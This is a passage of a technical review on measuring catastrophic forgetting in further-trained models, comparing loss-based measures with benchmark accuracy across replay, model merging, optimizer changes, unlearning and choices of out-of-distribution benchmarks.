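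An average loss of 0.07 nats per answer means that at most about 10% of the answers are wrong. Each answer's loss must be summed over its tokens, not averaged. At 0.69 nats, the limit allows every answer to be wrong, so it is useful only for tasks the model does very well.

An answer-only loss has a different advantage on harder tasks, where it keeps changing while accuracy stays at chance. In *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer et al., 2025), one model never did better than chance on the harder part of ARC, but its loss on the correct answers still fell along a smooth curve as pre-training went on. This makes the loss useful as an early sign of learning or forgetting, but a steady improvement in it doesn't show that the model can answer the questions.

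The usual way to connect the two is an S-shaped curve. Sun and colleagues predict the score in a domain from the loss $L$ on its passages as

$$f(L)=\gamma+\frac{1-\gamma}{1+e^{\alpha(L-\beta)}}$$

where $\gamma$ is the score expected from guessing, $\beta$ is the loss at the middle of the curve and $\alpha$ sets its steepness. Take $\gamma=0.25$, $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=1$, which are made-up values. A rise of 0.1 nats then has very different effects depending on where the model started:

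| Loss before | Loss after | Predicted accuracy before | Predicted accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| 1.0 | 1.1 | 62.5% | 53.3% |
| 2.0 | 2.1 | 25.5% | 25.3% |

A higher loss can reliably mean lower accuracy even though an increase of one nat doesn't always lower accuracy by the same number of percentage points. To convert loss to accuracy, a researcher needs to know the curve relating them for each task, and fitting that curve requires measuring accuracy on at least some models.

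### Equal losses from different training

A curve fitted to one set of models is only useful for others if training methods don't change it. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed that training methods can change it. They generated artificial text from a known grammar so they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which was 3.196 nats. They pre-trained two models with the same architecture and 235 million parameters each to fill in missing words. They trained one normally and gave the other an additional objective designed to make it worse at later tasks without changing its loss.

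To test the models, they trained a simple classifier on each one's internal representations to identify hidden grammatical symbols in a sentence:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The two trained models differ by 0.002 nats in loss and by about 7 points in accuracy. The lookup table is an imaginary model whose internal representations are just the correct probabilities. It has a perfect loss but does worst on both tasks.

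Liu and colleagues found that models did better when their weights were in a flatter region of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss less. The normal model's loss was less than half as curved as the other model's. Watts and colleagues later used SAM to encourage this flatness in order to reduce forgetting.

However, these tests measure what a new classifier can extract from a model, not what the model itself writes. Two models that make identical predictions after every prompt will give identical answers, even if their representations differ. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how well a model will learn its next task than of what it can do now.

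The evidence from natural text is less clear, but it supports the same conclusion. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model by varying the training objective and the data. They fine-tuned each version on several kinds of task and checked, for each of the 1,225 possible pairs, whether the version with the lower perplexity did better. Picking at random would have been right half the time, but the lower-perplexity version did better in only 33% of pairs on commonsense reasoning, 38% on answering questions from retrieved documents and 35% on answering from memory.

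A result so far below 50% means that lower perplexity usually went with worse performance. This is probably because some versions had learned to fill in missing stretches of text, which can hurt ordinary next-token prediction but helps with later fine-tuning. Perplexity on missing stretches was a better guide, at 61% to 70%. Few researchers studying forgetting would compare models with such different objectives, but they do compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, whose objectives also differ considerably.

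The choice of held-out text can also reverse a comparison. Lourie and colleagues compared models pre-trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models pre-trained on RedPajama, a broader mix. When they measured loss on C4 text, models from both groups with the same loss did equally well on HellaSwag, a test about everyday scenes. When they measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models seemed much better at HellaSwag for a given loss, presumably because RedPajama contains far more code, which lowers the loss on code without helping much with everyday scenes. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the group that looked better changed with the held-out text.

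### When equal losses do mean equal abilities

Loss is still a very good surrogate under some conditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, changing one aspect of training at a time. Changing the pre-training data substantially shifted the relation between general loss and answer-only loss. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had little or no effect. The tokenizer and architecture usually had only a small effect, even between Llama and Mamba, whose architectures are very different.

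Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this the "perplexity-capability correspondence", meaning that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities if their pre-training data are the same. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of stretching a limited supply of text and found a similar pattern. Across all sizes and methods, models fell on a single curve relating general loss to average accuracy on five benchmarks. They again fell on a single curve when the paper used an answer-only loss for three harder benchmarks on which accuracy was close to chance.

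Further training doesn't meet the condition, because it changes the data. Thede and colleagues added only about 5 billion tokens of new text to the roughly 20 trillion used in Nemotron's pre-training, a ratio of 1 to 4,000. They show that an ideal learner that weighted all tokens equally, regardless of order, would forget almost nothing. But without replay, Nemotron's loss on general text rose by 0.41 nats after training on German and 0.55 after training on legal text. The most recent data evidently affect the model far more than their share of the total would suggest, so models that learned from different recent data may well follow different curves.

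The experiment in this literature that most resembles further training supports this. Sun and colleagues switched a model's training data partway through and fitted a separate curve from loss to benchmark scores for each stage. The curves had a large gap at the switch when loss was measured on ordinary held-out text, but the relation stayed consistent when it was measured on their purpose-built passages. It therefore seems possible to make a loss that keeps the same relation to benchmark scores when the training data changes, but the text has to match the abilities being measured, and someone has to choose those abilities first.

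Comparing losses is safer between two runs of the same method on the same new data. If the runs differ only in learning rate or model size, the results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that their losses are probably comparable. Comparing full fine-tuning with replay, model merging or reinforcement learning is riskier, although these are the comparisons for which researchers most often want a measure that takes little compute.

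### When training targets the measured loss

Replay makes a low measured loss weaker evidence that the model hasn't forgotten, especially when the held-out text resembles the replay data. Thede and colleagues take the held-out text and the replay data from the same 14 sources. They exclude 1% of each source from training, so the model can't lower the measured loss by memorizing the test passages. But it can still lower it by learning features of each source, such as its topics, layout and stock phrases.

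Suppose 5% of the tokens in a source are standard headers and notices, and replay raises the model's typical probability for them from 0.5 to 0.9. The average loss falls by $0.05\times\ln(0.9/0.5)$, or 0.03 nats, but the model has recovered no useful ability. This drop is about as large as the total loss forgetting that Thede and colleagues report for their 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with their own replay method (0.028 nats on German and 0.031 on legal text), so it could hide half of the real damage. This is less likely on native text, whose headers the original model has already learned, than on proxy text, where the slope of the loss needn't be zero.

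Thede and colleagues also describe choosing replay examples by the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which doesn't reward fitting the source. They didn't use this method because it requires storing or recomputing the original model's whole distribution at every token, while theirs needs only one number per sequence.

Using a loss to choose between models causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions with different settings and keeps the one with the smallest rise in loss. The versions differ partly in what they retain and partly in how well they happen to suit the held-out text. If these two sources of variation are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, on average only half of the chosen version's apparent advantage is real.

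If the replay text is broad and comes from the original pre-training data, training on it should preserve real abilities, and the loss after replay should be low for that reason. But the loss could also be low because the model has only become better at predicting text like the replay data. One way to distinguish the two cases would be to leave an entire source out of the replay data and measure the loss on that source. Since the data already has 14 labelled sources, this would require another training run but no new text.

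Accuracy also becomes a less reliable measure of forgetting when developers train on questthat resemble the test or choose the settings with the best score. But most replay methods train on general text rather than benchmark questions, so in practice replay makes the loss unreliable more often than it makes benchmark accuracy unreliable.

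## Experiments that measured both loss and accuracy

Few studies of forgetting report both a loss and an accuracy for the same models. *Replay on Demand*, by Thede and colleagues, reports both for 49 further-trained models, the largest such set. Loss and accuracy agree closely when the models differ only in how strongly one method was applied, but often disagree across different methods.

### Replay and model merging

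The experiments cover five settings: Nemotron 12B and Qwen3.5 9B, each trained on legal text and on German, and Qwen3.5 4B, trained on German. Most runs used about 12 billion tokens. Thede and colleagues compare three ways of limiting forgetting:

- In fixed replay, general text makes up a constant share of the training text, from 10% to 65%.
- Model merging averages the weights of the original model and the model trained without replay. A 40% merge takes 40% of each weight from the trained model and 60% from the original.
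- Replay on Demand, their own method, considers twice as many examples at each step as the training batch can hold. An example of new text scores higher the further the model's loss on it is above that of a specialist already trained on such text. An example of general text scores higher the more its loss has risen since the start. The top half goes into the batch, so replay begins at zero and grows as the model forgets.

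They measured accuracy with multiple-choice questions in four groups: knowledge, reasoning, common sense and multilingual ability. For each group they took the drop from the original model, counted any gain as zero, and averaged the four drops. These are the results for Nemotron on legal text:

| Model | Loss on legal text | Rise in loss on general text (nats) | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
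| Original | 1.492 | 0 | 0 |
| No replay | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| 10% replay | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| 20% replay | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| 50% replay | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |
| Replay on Demand | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |
| 20% merge | 1.225 | 0.038 | 0.0 |
| 40% merge | 1.100 | 0.135 | 0.5 |
| 60% merge | 1.013 | 0.256 | 3.0 |
| 80% merge | 0.970 | 0.390 | 6.4 |

Each setting has four fixed-replay runs with the same training budget, counting the one without replay, which makes 30 pairs across all settings. In every pair, the model with the smaller rise in loss also lost less accuracy. The same is true of all 30 pairs of merged models. These results support using loss to measure forgetting, but the test is fairly easy, because each series varies only the strength of protection and almost any measure of damage would track that.

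The rise in loss is a poor guide to lost accuracy when comparing fixed replay with merging. Each setting has three replay shares and four merges, which gives 60 pairs across all settings. The model with the smaller rise in loss had lost less accuracy in only 22 of them, so picking the model with the larger rise would have been right more often.

The 10% replay run and the 40% merge show how much loss and accuracy can disagree. Their losses on general text rose by nearly the same amount, 0.125 and 0.135 nats, each a bit under a quarter of the rise without replay. But the replay run lost 6.7 points of accuracy, more than half of what the model lost without replay, while the merge lost 0.5 points.

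The merged model had also learned less, with its loss on legal text falling about three-quarters as much as the replay run's. This matters when choosing a method, but the surrogate loss was still a poor measure of forgetting, since it should have shown that the merged model had forgotten less.

It's also possible to compare the methods at equal learning, because in every setting the 80% merge happens to match one of the replay runs to within 0.002 nats on the new text:

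| Setting | Matching replay share | Rise in loss, replay | Rise in loss, merge | Accuracy lost, replay | Accuracy lost, merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 12B, legal | 20% | 0.082 | 0.390 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| Nemotron 12B, German | 32% | 0.077 | 0.289 | 4.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen 9B, legal | 10% | 0.075 | 0.412 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen 9B, German | 32% | 0.019 | 0.292 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 4B, German | 32% | 0.020 | 0.374 | 7.9 | 12.2 |

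Replay does better than the merge on both measures in every row, but the gap is much larger in loss than in accuracy. The merge raises loss about 4 to 19 times as much as the replay run does, but lowers accuracy only 1.1 to 1.5 times as much.

The drop in accuracy per nat of increased loss varied widely across these results. Without replay, accuracy fell by 22 to 26 points per nat in four of the settings and by 38 in the fifth. For the 40% merge of Qwen 9B on legal text, it fell by about 2 points per nat. For Qwen 4B with 65% replay on German, the ratio was more than 1,000 points per nat, because accuracy fell by 6.7 points while the loss rose by only 0.006 nats.

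### Why the two methods come apart

Thede and colleagues don't explain the gap between replay and merging, but two of the effects in the previous section could produce it. A merge moves the model only part of the way toward its new predictions. Its probabilities change on most text, which raises the loss, but correct answers that were much more probable than the alternatives remain the most probable. Replay trains the model on text from the same sources as the held-out text, so it lowers the measured loss directly but restores other abilities only to the extent that they depend on predicting that text.

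A merged model may change many answers in both directions, with newly correct answers offsetting newly wrong ones. Average accuracy barely fell in the 20% merges, but results for each question are needed to show how many correct answers they lost. Calculating the loss on the correct answers alone would also help. If that loss rose more for the replay runs than for the merges, the problem would be the general text. Otherwise, it would be the step from probabilities to answers. Neither check requires more training.

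Thede and colleagues discuss a smaller disagreement between loss and accuracy when comparing Replay on Demand with fixed replay on the Qwen models. In all three Qwen settings, Replay on Demand raised the loss less than one of the fixed-replay runs but lowered accuracy more. On German with Qwen 9B, for example, it raised the loss by 0.028 nats and lowered accuracy by 6.1 points, while 17% fixed replay raised the loss by 0.035 nats and lowered accuracy by 5.2 points.

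They attribute this to the proxy text, since a model can lower its loss on such text by learning to fit it. The gap between Replay on Demand and fixed replay was widest in reasoning and mathematics. On German, Qwen 9B lost about 10 points on those tests without replay and about 6 with Replay on Demand, which was still a larger loss than in either fixed-replay run they compared. Replay on Demand also lagged on the multilingual tests, many of which are translated reasoning and mathematics questions. On knowledge questions, it did about as well as fixed replay.

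A Verilog experiment by Marek and colleagues supports the idea that fitting the text is the problem. Next-token training on OLMo's data made Llama forget more, but a KL penalty on the same text almost completely prevented the forgetting.

Proxy text can't be the main reason that loss and accuracy disagree when replay is compared with merging. Nemotron's replay and held-out text came from its own pre-training data, yet the model with the smaller rise in loss also lost less accuracy in only 10 of 24 pairs. For the Qwen models, which used proxy text, this happened in 12 of 36 pairs. Using a model's own pre-training text may help somewhat, but it didn't make loss a reliable guide to which model lost less accuracy.

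Replay also looked more effective when measured by loss than by accuracy. Replay on Demand removed 82% to 95% of the rise in loss seen without replay, depending on the setting, but only 43% to 60% of the drop in accuracy. A developer who checked only the loss on the Qwen models would think the method had nearly eliminated forgetting.

Thede and colleagues also trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron on German. Without replay, its loss rose by 0.437 nats, close to the 0.407 nats for the 12-billion-parameter model, but its accuracy fell by only 5.0 points, compared with 9.6 for the smaller model. The two models have different architectures, so size may not explain the difference. Still, the accuracy drop per nat measured on a small model may not hold for a larger one, even when the method and the new text are the same.

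Each of these results comes from one training run, and Thede and colleagues warn against interpreting small differences, so gaps of a few tenths of a point don't support any conclusions. The gap between replay and merging is more reliable because it is often several points wide and recurs in all five settings. Counting gains as zero can inflate the measured drop in accuracy, but is unlikely to inflate it by 6.7 points. For loss, counting gains as zero makes the mismatch look smaller than it is, because including any falls in loss would lower the replay runs' average further.

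### A change to the optimizer

The most favorable evidence for the loss comes from *A Deafening Silence*, which changes one setting of the training program and leaves the data alone. Han and colleagues trace much of the forgetting to tokens that rarely or never appear in the new text. A model has an output embedding for each token, a list of weights that determines how strongly it predicts that token. If $h$ is the model's internal summary of the text so far, the gradient for token $t$'s embedding is

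$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t}=\bigl(p_t-\mathbf{1}[t=y]\bigr)\,h$$

where $p_t$ is the token's probability and $\mathbf{1}[t=y]$ is 1 if the token actually came next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never comes next, only $p_t h$ is left. This push is tiny, but it always makes the token less likely.

The optimizer, Adam, then turns the tiny gradient into a large step. It divides the recent average gradient by a measure of the gradient's usual size, $\sqrt{\hat v}$, plus a small constant $\epsilon$. When the gradients consistently point the same way, the average is nearly as large as $\sqrt{\hat v}$, so the weight moves by close to the full learning rate even if the gradients are tiny. For example, if $\sqrt{\hat v}$ is $5\times10^{-8}$, the weight moves at about 83% of the learning rate with the default $\epsilon$ of $10^{-8}$, but at only 0.05% with an $\epsilon$ of $10^{-4}$. Han and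 colleagues raise $\epsilon$ in this way for the output embeddings only. When they trained models on Korean without replay, this removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting measured by loss in seven of eight settings, generally without harming what the models learned. They excluded the eighth, the smallest model, from this range because its training broke down at the usual learning rate.

A fix like this could lower the loss without preserving any ability. If training on Korean makes all English words less likely by a similar factor, the loss on English rises, but the model may still rank four English answers in the same order. Han and colleagues recognized this and checked the accuracy of two Pythia models after training them on mathematics. They used five tests, including LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

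| Test | Original 6.9B model | After training, default $\epsilon$ | After training, raised $\epsilon$ | Share of the drop removed, 6.9B | Share of the drop removed, 1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 61.05 | 60.00 | 65.17 | Over 100% | 52% |
| HellaSwag | 63.24 | 57.89 | 62.06 | 78% | 46% |
| PIQA | 76.22 | 72.09 | 73.23 | 28% | 49% |
| ARC, easier part | 67.26 | 64.02 | 65.32 | 40% | 36% |
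| WinoGrande | 61.64 | 59.35 | 61.01 | 72% | 77% |
| Average | 65.88 | 62.67 | 65.36 | 84% | 49% |

The two measures nearly match for the model with 1.4 billion parameters, where the fix removed 49.1% of the forgetting measured by loss and 49.0% measured by accuracy. For the larger model, it removed 73.9% by loss and 83.6% by accuracy. Han and colleagues conclude that loss is a conservative measure and may understate the benefit.

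The conclusion about the larger model depends on LAMBADA, where the fixed model scored 4.1 points higher than the original. That gain offsets most of the fixed model's combined drop on the other four tests. Without LAMBADA, the average drop is 3.75 points with the default setting and 1.69 with the fix, so the fix removed 55% of the forgetting. Keeping LAMBADA but counting its gain as zero, as Thede and colleagues would, gives 58%. Either way, the loss overstates the benefit. For the smaller model, leaving out LAMBADA only changes the figure from 49% to 47%.

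The fix helps by both measures, but for the larger model they differ on how much. This is roughly what the pre-training studies would suggest, since changing the optimizer settings there had little effect on the relation between loss and accuracy. The tests are also similar to the loss, since LAMBADA is next-word prediction and the other four score the model by the probabilities it gives to pieces of text.

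The accuracy check also doesn't cover the case where a mismatch between loss and accuracy seems most likely. Han and colleagues calculate how much of the old text consists of tokens that are rare in the new text (fewer than 1,000 occurrences). With the Pythia tokenizer, the share is 34% when the new text is mathematics and 63% when it is Korean. The accuracy check used mathematics, with a weaker version of the fix and 1% replay. The main results are for Korean without replay, and they measure only loss. Testing the Korean models on English questions would show whether the fix preserves ability where it changes the most tokens.

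### Deliberate forgetting

Studies of unlearning also report both loss and accuracy. Unlearning is further training intended to remove particular knowledge, such as private or dangerous information, without affecting what else the model has learned. Any damage to that other learning is catastrophic forgetting.

Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, made models unlearn sets of 50 Wikipedia passages and measured how far the damage spread. They did this with 100 sets on ten topics. For one combination, Llama 3.1 8B and gradient ascent (training the model to raise its loss on the chosen passages), they also wrote multiple-choice questions based on the passages and asked them without showing the text:

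| Passages | Perplexity after unlearning, relative to before | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Drop reported (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for unlearning | 4.97 times | 61.4% | 52.1% | 9.3 |
| Others on the same topic | 3.49 times | 57.9% | 54.3% | 3.6 |
| Other topics | 2.31 times | 59.0% | 56.2% | 2.9 |

Both measures rank the three groups in the same order, which is mildly encouraging. But two unrelated measures would agree one time in six by chance, and the last two drops differ by only 0.7 points. Su and colleagues present the test as a check on one configuration and don't claim that it validates perplexity for their other models and methods.

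The changes in loss and accuracy match less closely in size than in rank. After gradient ascent, perplexity on other topics more than doubled (a rise of roughly 0.8 nats in loss), yet accuracy fell by less than 3 points. Nemotron lost 12 points of accuracy after a rise of 0.55 nats. This comparison is rough because the models, tokenizers and tests all differ. Gradient ascent is also an unusual kind of training, because it rewards the model for giving low probability to ordinary text, and a model can do that while still giving the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Replay trains the model to lower the loss instead, which similarly makes the loss look too good.

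*Compared to What?* (2026) reports a wider disagreement between loss and accuracy. Its experiments taught GPT-2 and a Qwen3 model a set of facts, then tested several ways of making the models forget them. The aim was to cut accuracy on those facts to 15% or less while keeping perplexity within 1.2 times its earlier value, which means a rise in loss of at most 0.18 nats.

On GPT-2, a method called RMU pushed perplexity over the limit before accuracy on the facts fell below 99%, in all three configurations. In models built to suppress the facts, accuracy fell to 14.6% with hardly any rise in perplexity. On Qwen3, two other methods first reached the accuracy target only after perplexity had risen to 1.23 to 1.4 times its earlier value. In a second round, one run of one of these methods reached the target at 1.06 times the earlier value.

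Dilution can explain how a model loses a few facts without a visible rise in average loss, but it can't explain the RMU result, which is a bigger problem for using loss to measure forgetting. In that case, perplexity rose even though the model retained nearly all of the facts.

### The loss before further training

Developers sometimes also use the loss to choose which original model to fine-tune, because a lower loss usually means a better model. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that the model with the lower loss isn't always a safe choice.

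"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" took checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions, using the best learning rate for each checkpoint. Before fine-tuning, longer pre-training improved the scores on every test. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did about 2% worse on the ARC science questions and 3% worse on a test of following instructions than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, it was about as good as a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. The paper found no such effect in a model with 7 billion parameters, at least up to 3 trillion tokens.

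To find out why, Springer and colleagues pre-trained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They measured perplexity on web text instead of accuracy, which is too noisy for models of this size. At a fixed fine-tuning learning rate, the increase in perplexity caused by fine-tuning grew steadily with the length of pre-training. At high enough rates, it eventually outweighed the improvement from longer pre-training. Even with the best learning rate for each model, perplexity on web text still got worse with very long pre-training for four of the six fine-tuning datasets.

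Adding random noise to the weights had a similar effect, and for a simple linear network Springer and colleagues can show why. The network learns the features of its data one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma_n$ reduces the loss by $\sigma_n^2$. It also gives the noise something new to damage, which adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma_n$ to the loss, where $d$ is the width of the network and $\gamma$ is the size of the noise. The net change is

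$$\bigl(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n\bigr)\,\sigma_n$$

For strong features this is negative, so learning them helps. Once the remaining features are weaker than $2d\gamma^2$, learning another makes the noisy network worse, although it still improves the network without noise.

The length of pre-training may not fully explain the OLMo-1B results. The checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate was falling, so the later ones had also trained at lower rates. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that fine-tuning at a fixed rate causes more forgetting in checkpoints taken after the pre-training learning rate has fallen. In one model, SmolLM, forgetting jumped exactly where the decline began. Springer and colleagues had removed this difference from their small models by lowering the rate to zero in every run. Those models still became more fragile with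 longer pre-training, so both the length of pre-training and the falling learning rate seem to contribute.

Watts and colleagues show that pre-trained models with the same loss can differ in how much they forget. Models pre-trained with SAM consistently forgot less than models pre-trained with AdamW to the same loss. They also varied the length of the learning rate decay at the end of pre-training. Decaying over the last 20% of training gave the lowest loss before fine-tuning, but decaying over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best results after fine-tuning on code.

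These results don't undermine loss forgetting as a measure, because it compares the loss before and after further training. In the small models, the damage appeared in the loss after fine-tuning, though not in the loss before it. The OLMo-1B results do show that a good loss in the original model doesn't guarantee good accuracy later. The small models' perplexity followed the same pattern as OLMo-1B's accuracy, but Springer and colleagues report no direct comparison of the two measures after fine-tuning.

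### When loss and accuracy agreed

The agreement was best when the models differed in only one respect and worst when they came from different methods:

| Comparison | What differed between the models | Did loss and accuracy agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Thede and colleagues, fixed replay | Share of replay | Yes, on the order in all 30 pairs |
| Thede and colleagues, merging | Share of the trained model | Yes, on the order in all 30 pairs |
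| Thede and colleagues, fixed replay against merging | Method | Usually not: same order in 22 of 60 pairs |
| Thede and colleagues, Replay on Demand against fixed replay, Qwen | How the replay examples were chosen, with proxy text | Partly: at least one reversal in each of three settings |
| Han and colleagues, 1.4B model | One optimizer setting | Yes: 49% of forgetting removed by both measures |
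| Han and colleagues, 6.9B model | One optimizer setting | On the direction; 74% removed by loss, 84% by accuracy, or 55% without LAMBADA |
| Su and colleagues | Distance of the test passages from the unlearned ones | Yes, on the order of three groups |
| *Compared to What?* | Unlearning method | No: similar perplexity limits, very different accuracy on the facts |

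## Testing retention on out-of-distribution benchmarks

A model can appear to have forgotten little because the test resembles the data used to prevent forgetting. In *Replay on Demand*, for instance, the held-out text and the replay text came from the same 14 sources, and replay looked more effective on the held-out text than on benchmark questions. A benchmark unlike the data used to prevent forgetting is a harder test. Researchers call a benchmark out-of-distribution when its data differ in kind from some reference set, but they don't always specify the set.

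### Outside which data?

Suppose a developer trains a model on legal text, replays web pages and mathematics problems to limit forgetting, and measures the loss on held-out web pages. Whether a test counts as out-of-distribution depends on which of these datasets it is compared with:

| Test | Legal training text | Replay data | Text used for the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law | Inside | Outside | Outside |
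| Grade-school mathematics | Outside | Inside | Outside |
| Facts common on web pages | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Use of software tools | Outside | Outside | Outside |

A good mathematics score would show that replaying mathematics data preserves mathematical ability, but it would be weak evidence about abilities whose data was not replayed. The tool-use test is better evidence about those abilities.

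Real studies have the same overlaps. In *CapTrack*, Thede and colleagues fine-tuned models on 60,000 examples, half of them legal or medical and half general data meant to preserve broad abilities. The general data included questions that require combining several documents. HotpotQA, one of their retention tests, contains the same kind of question, so it is close to the general data even though it is far from the legal data.

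The original model must also have the ability being tested. If it never learned Greek, a Greek test can't show forgetting, even though the test is outside all three datasets.

### Shifted inputs and unrelated abilities

Researchers call two different tests "out-of-distribution". The first measures whether a model can still do a newly learned task when the inputs change. ImageNet, for example, has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers often test models fine-tuned on it with sketches or paintings of the same classes. The second measures whether the model keeps old abilities unrelated to the new task.

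A model can do well on shifted versions of its fine-tuning task and still lose abilities it had before fine-tuning. For example, fine-tuning on ImageNet might teach a model to recognize dogs so well that it also recognizes drawings of dogs, while damaging its ability to read traffic signs. That damage is forgetting in the sense used here, and a test on traffic signs would detect it, but a test on drawings of dogs would not.

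A benchmark's label doesn't always show which kind of test it is. HellaSwag and WinoGrande are about everyday scenes, so they measure an old ability in a model that has since been trained on legal data. But *CapTrack* lists them under "domain-shift robustness", which sounds like the first kind of test.

### Ten image tasks

An early study of the second kind used CLIP, an image-text model. CLIP has one network that turns images into features (lists of numbers) and another that does the same for text. OpenAI trained it on 400 million captioned images to give each image and its caption similar features. To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's features with those of each class name.

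In *Fine-tuning can cripple your foundation model; preserving features may be the solution*, Mukhoti and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ten image datasets, one at a time, and tested each resulting model on the others. Fine-tuning the image network can break its match with the text network, and accuracy would then fall even if the image features still separated the classes. They therefore froze the image network and trained a simple linear classifier on its features for each test dataset $D$. With $A_{\text{LP}}$ for the accuracy of that classifier, the change is

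$$\Delta_{\text{LP}}(D)=A_{\text{LP}}(\theta,D)-A_{\text{LP}}(\theta_0,D)$$

and a negative value means forgetting. This measures what a new classifier can still get from the features, so it may understate the loss to someone who uses CLIP without training one. Accuracy from class names alone also fell under most methods.

Two of the six fine-tuning methods trained the image network in the ordinary way and differed only in how they initialized the classifier. Two others added a penalty on the squared distance that the weights moved, and the last two also trained the text network. After fine-tuning on satellite images, every method lowered accuracy on each of eight other datasets, except that one of the penalized methods did not lower accuracy on the textures dataset.

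Mukhoti and colleagues then proposed penalizing changes in the features instead of changes in the weights:

$$L=L_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl\|\Phi_\theta(x_i)-\Phi_{\theta_0}(x_i)\bigr\|^2$$

Here $x_i$ is an image from the new task and $\Phi$ collects features from five points in the network. Using only the last layer's features worked much less well. These are the average changes on the other datasets, in percentage points:

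| Fine-tuned on | Ordinary fine-tuning | Classifier trained first | With weight penalty | With feature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | −11.12 | −8.73 | −2.11 | −0.29 |
| Handwritten digits | −8.76 | −6.02 | +1.49 | +2.64 |
| Traffic signs | −5.90 | −0.94 | +1.18 | +1.27 |
| Satellite images | −5.72 | −3.75 | −0.85 | +1.32 |
| Textures | −3.01 | −1.76 | +0.01 | +0.53 |
| Car models | −1.56 | −0.63 | +0.47 | −0.18 |
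| ImageNet | −1.26 | −0.87 | −0.10 | +0.35 |

Both penalized methods in the table also trained the classifier first. The feature penalty gave the best average on eight of the ten datasets, usually with little loss of accuracy on the new task. On traffic signs, accuracy was 97.8% with the feature penalty, 95.0% with the weight penalty, and 98.5% with ordinary fine-tuning.

This is good evidence because the feature penalty used only images from the new task, and the researchers chose its strength by accuracy on held-out images from that task. Keeping the features stable on satellite images also kept them stable on traffic signs and ordinary photographs. The benefit lasted through a sequence of three tasks. Accuracy on six datasets outside the sequence fell by 5.1 points with ordinary fine-tuning and rose by 0.1 points with the feature penalty.

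The averages depend heavily on which datasets they include. The ImageNet row covers seven other datasets, and ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet lowers their average by 1.26 points. When Mukhoti and colleagues compared CLIP with other models, they used only five of the seven, and the loss was 3.02 points. The fine-tuned model seems to be the same one, since its ImageNet accuracy is 82.02% in both places. If so, it gained about 3 points on average on the two missing datasets, car models and handwritten digits, and including them cut the average loss by more than half.

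The same comparison shows why testing on shifted inputs is not enough. In a 2022 paper about fine-tuned models that do poorly out of distribution, Kumar and colleagues proposed training the classifier first. This reduced forgetting in every row of the comparison, but after fine-tuning on ImageNet the model still lost 2.17 points on the five unrelated datasets.

### How the choice of benchmark decides the result

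The effect of benchmark choice is even larger in language models. Padmanabhan and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on invented news passages and tested it on seven benchmarks, none of them about news. The table also gives the score of the base model, the version from before instruction tuning and the rest of post-training:

| Benchmark | Base model | Original model | After training on news | Change (points) |
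|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 49.5 | 53.7 | 52.3 | −1.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1 | 30.3 | 28.4 | −1.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 42.1 | 42.9 | 38.3 | −4.6 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 38.1 | 39.8 | 40.7 | +0.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 57.2 | 80.7 | 65.8 | −14.9 |
| MATH-Hard (difficult mathematics) | 27.4 | 49.9 | 24.5 | −25.4 |
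| HumanEval (programming) | 56.1 | 78.7 | 69.5 | −9.2 |

A study that used only the first four tests would report an average loss of 1.7 points and might conclude that the model had forgotten almost nothing. With only the last three, the average loss would be 16.5 points. All seven tests are out-of-distribution in the sense that they are outside the further-training data, so that label doesn't settle which conclusion is right.

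Padmanabhan and colleagues attribute the pattern to when the model learned each skill. Post-training had raised each of the last three scores by more than 22 points and each of the first four by less than 5. Across the seven tests, the correlation between the gain from post-training and the later drop was 0.83 for this model, and 0.98, 0.94 and 0.56 for three others. They conclude that fine-tuning pushes a model back toward its pre-trained behavior.

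The correlation is somewhat inflated because the gain and the loss are both measured from the same original score. If that score is too high by chance, both go up. But chance errors of a few points can't account for gains and losses of 15 or 25 points.

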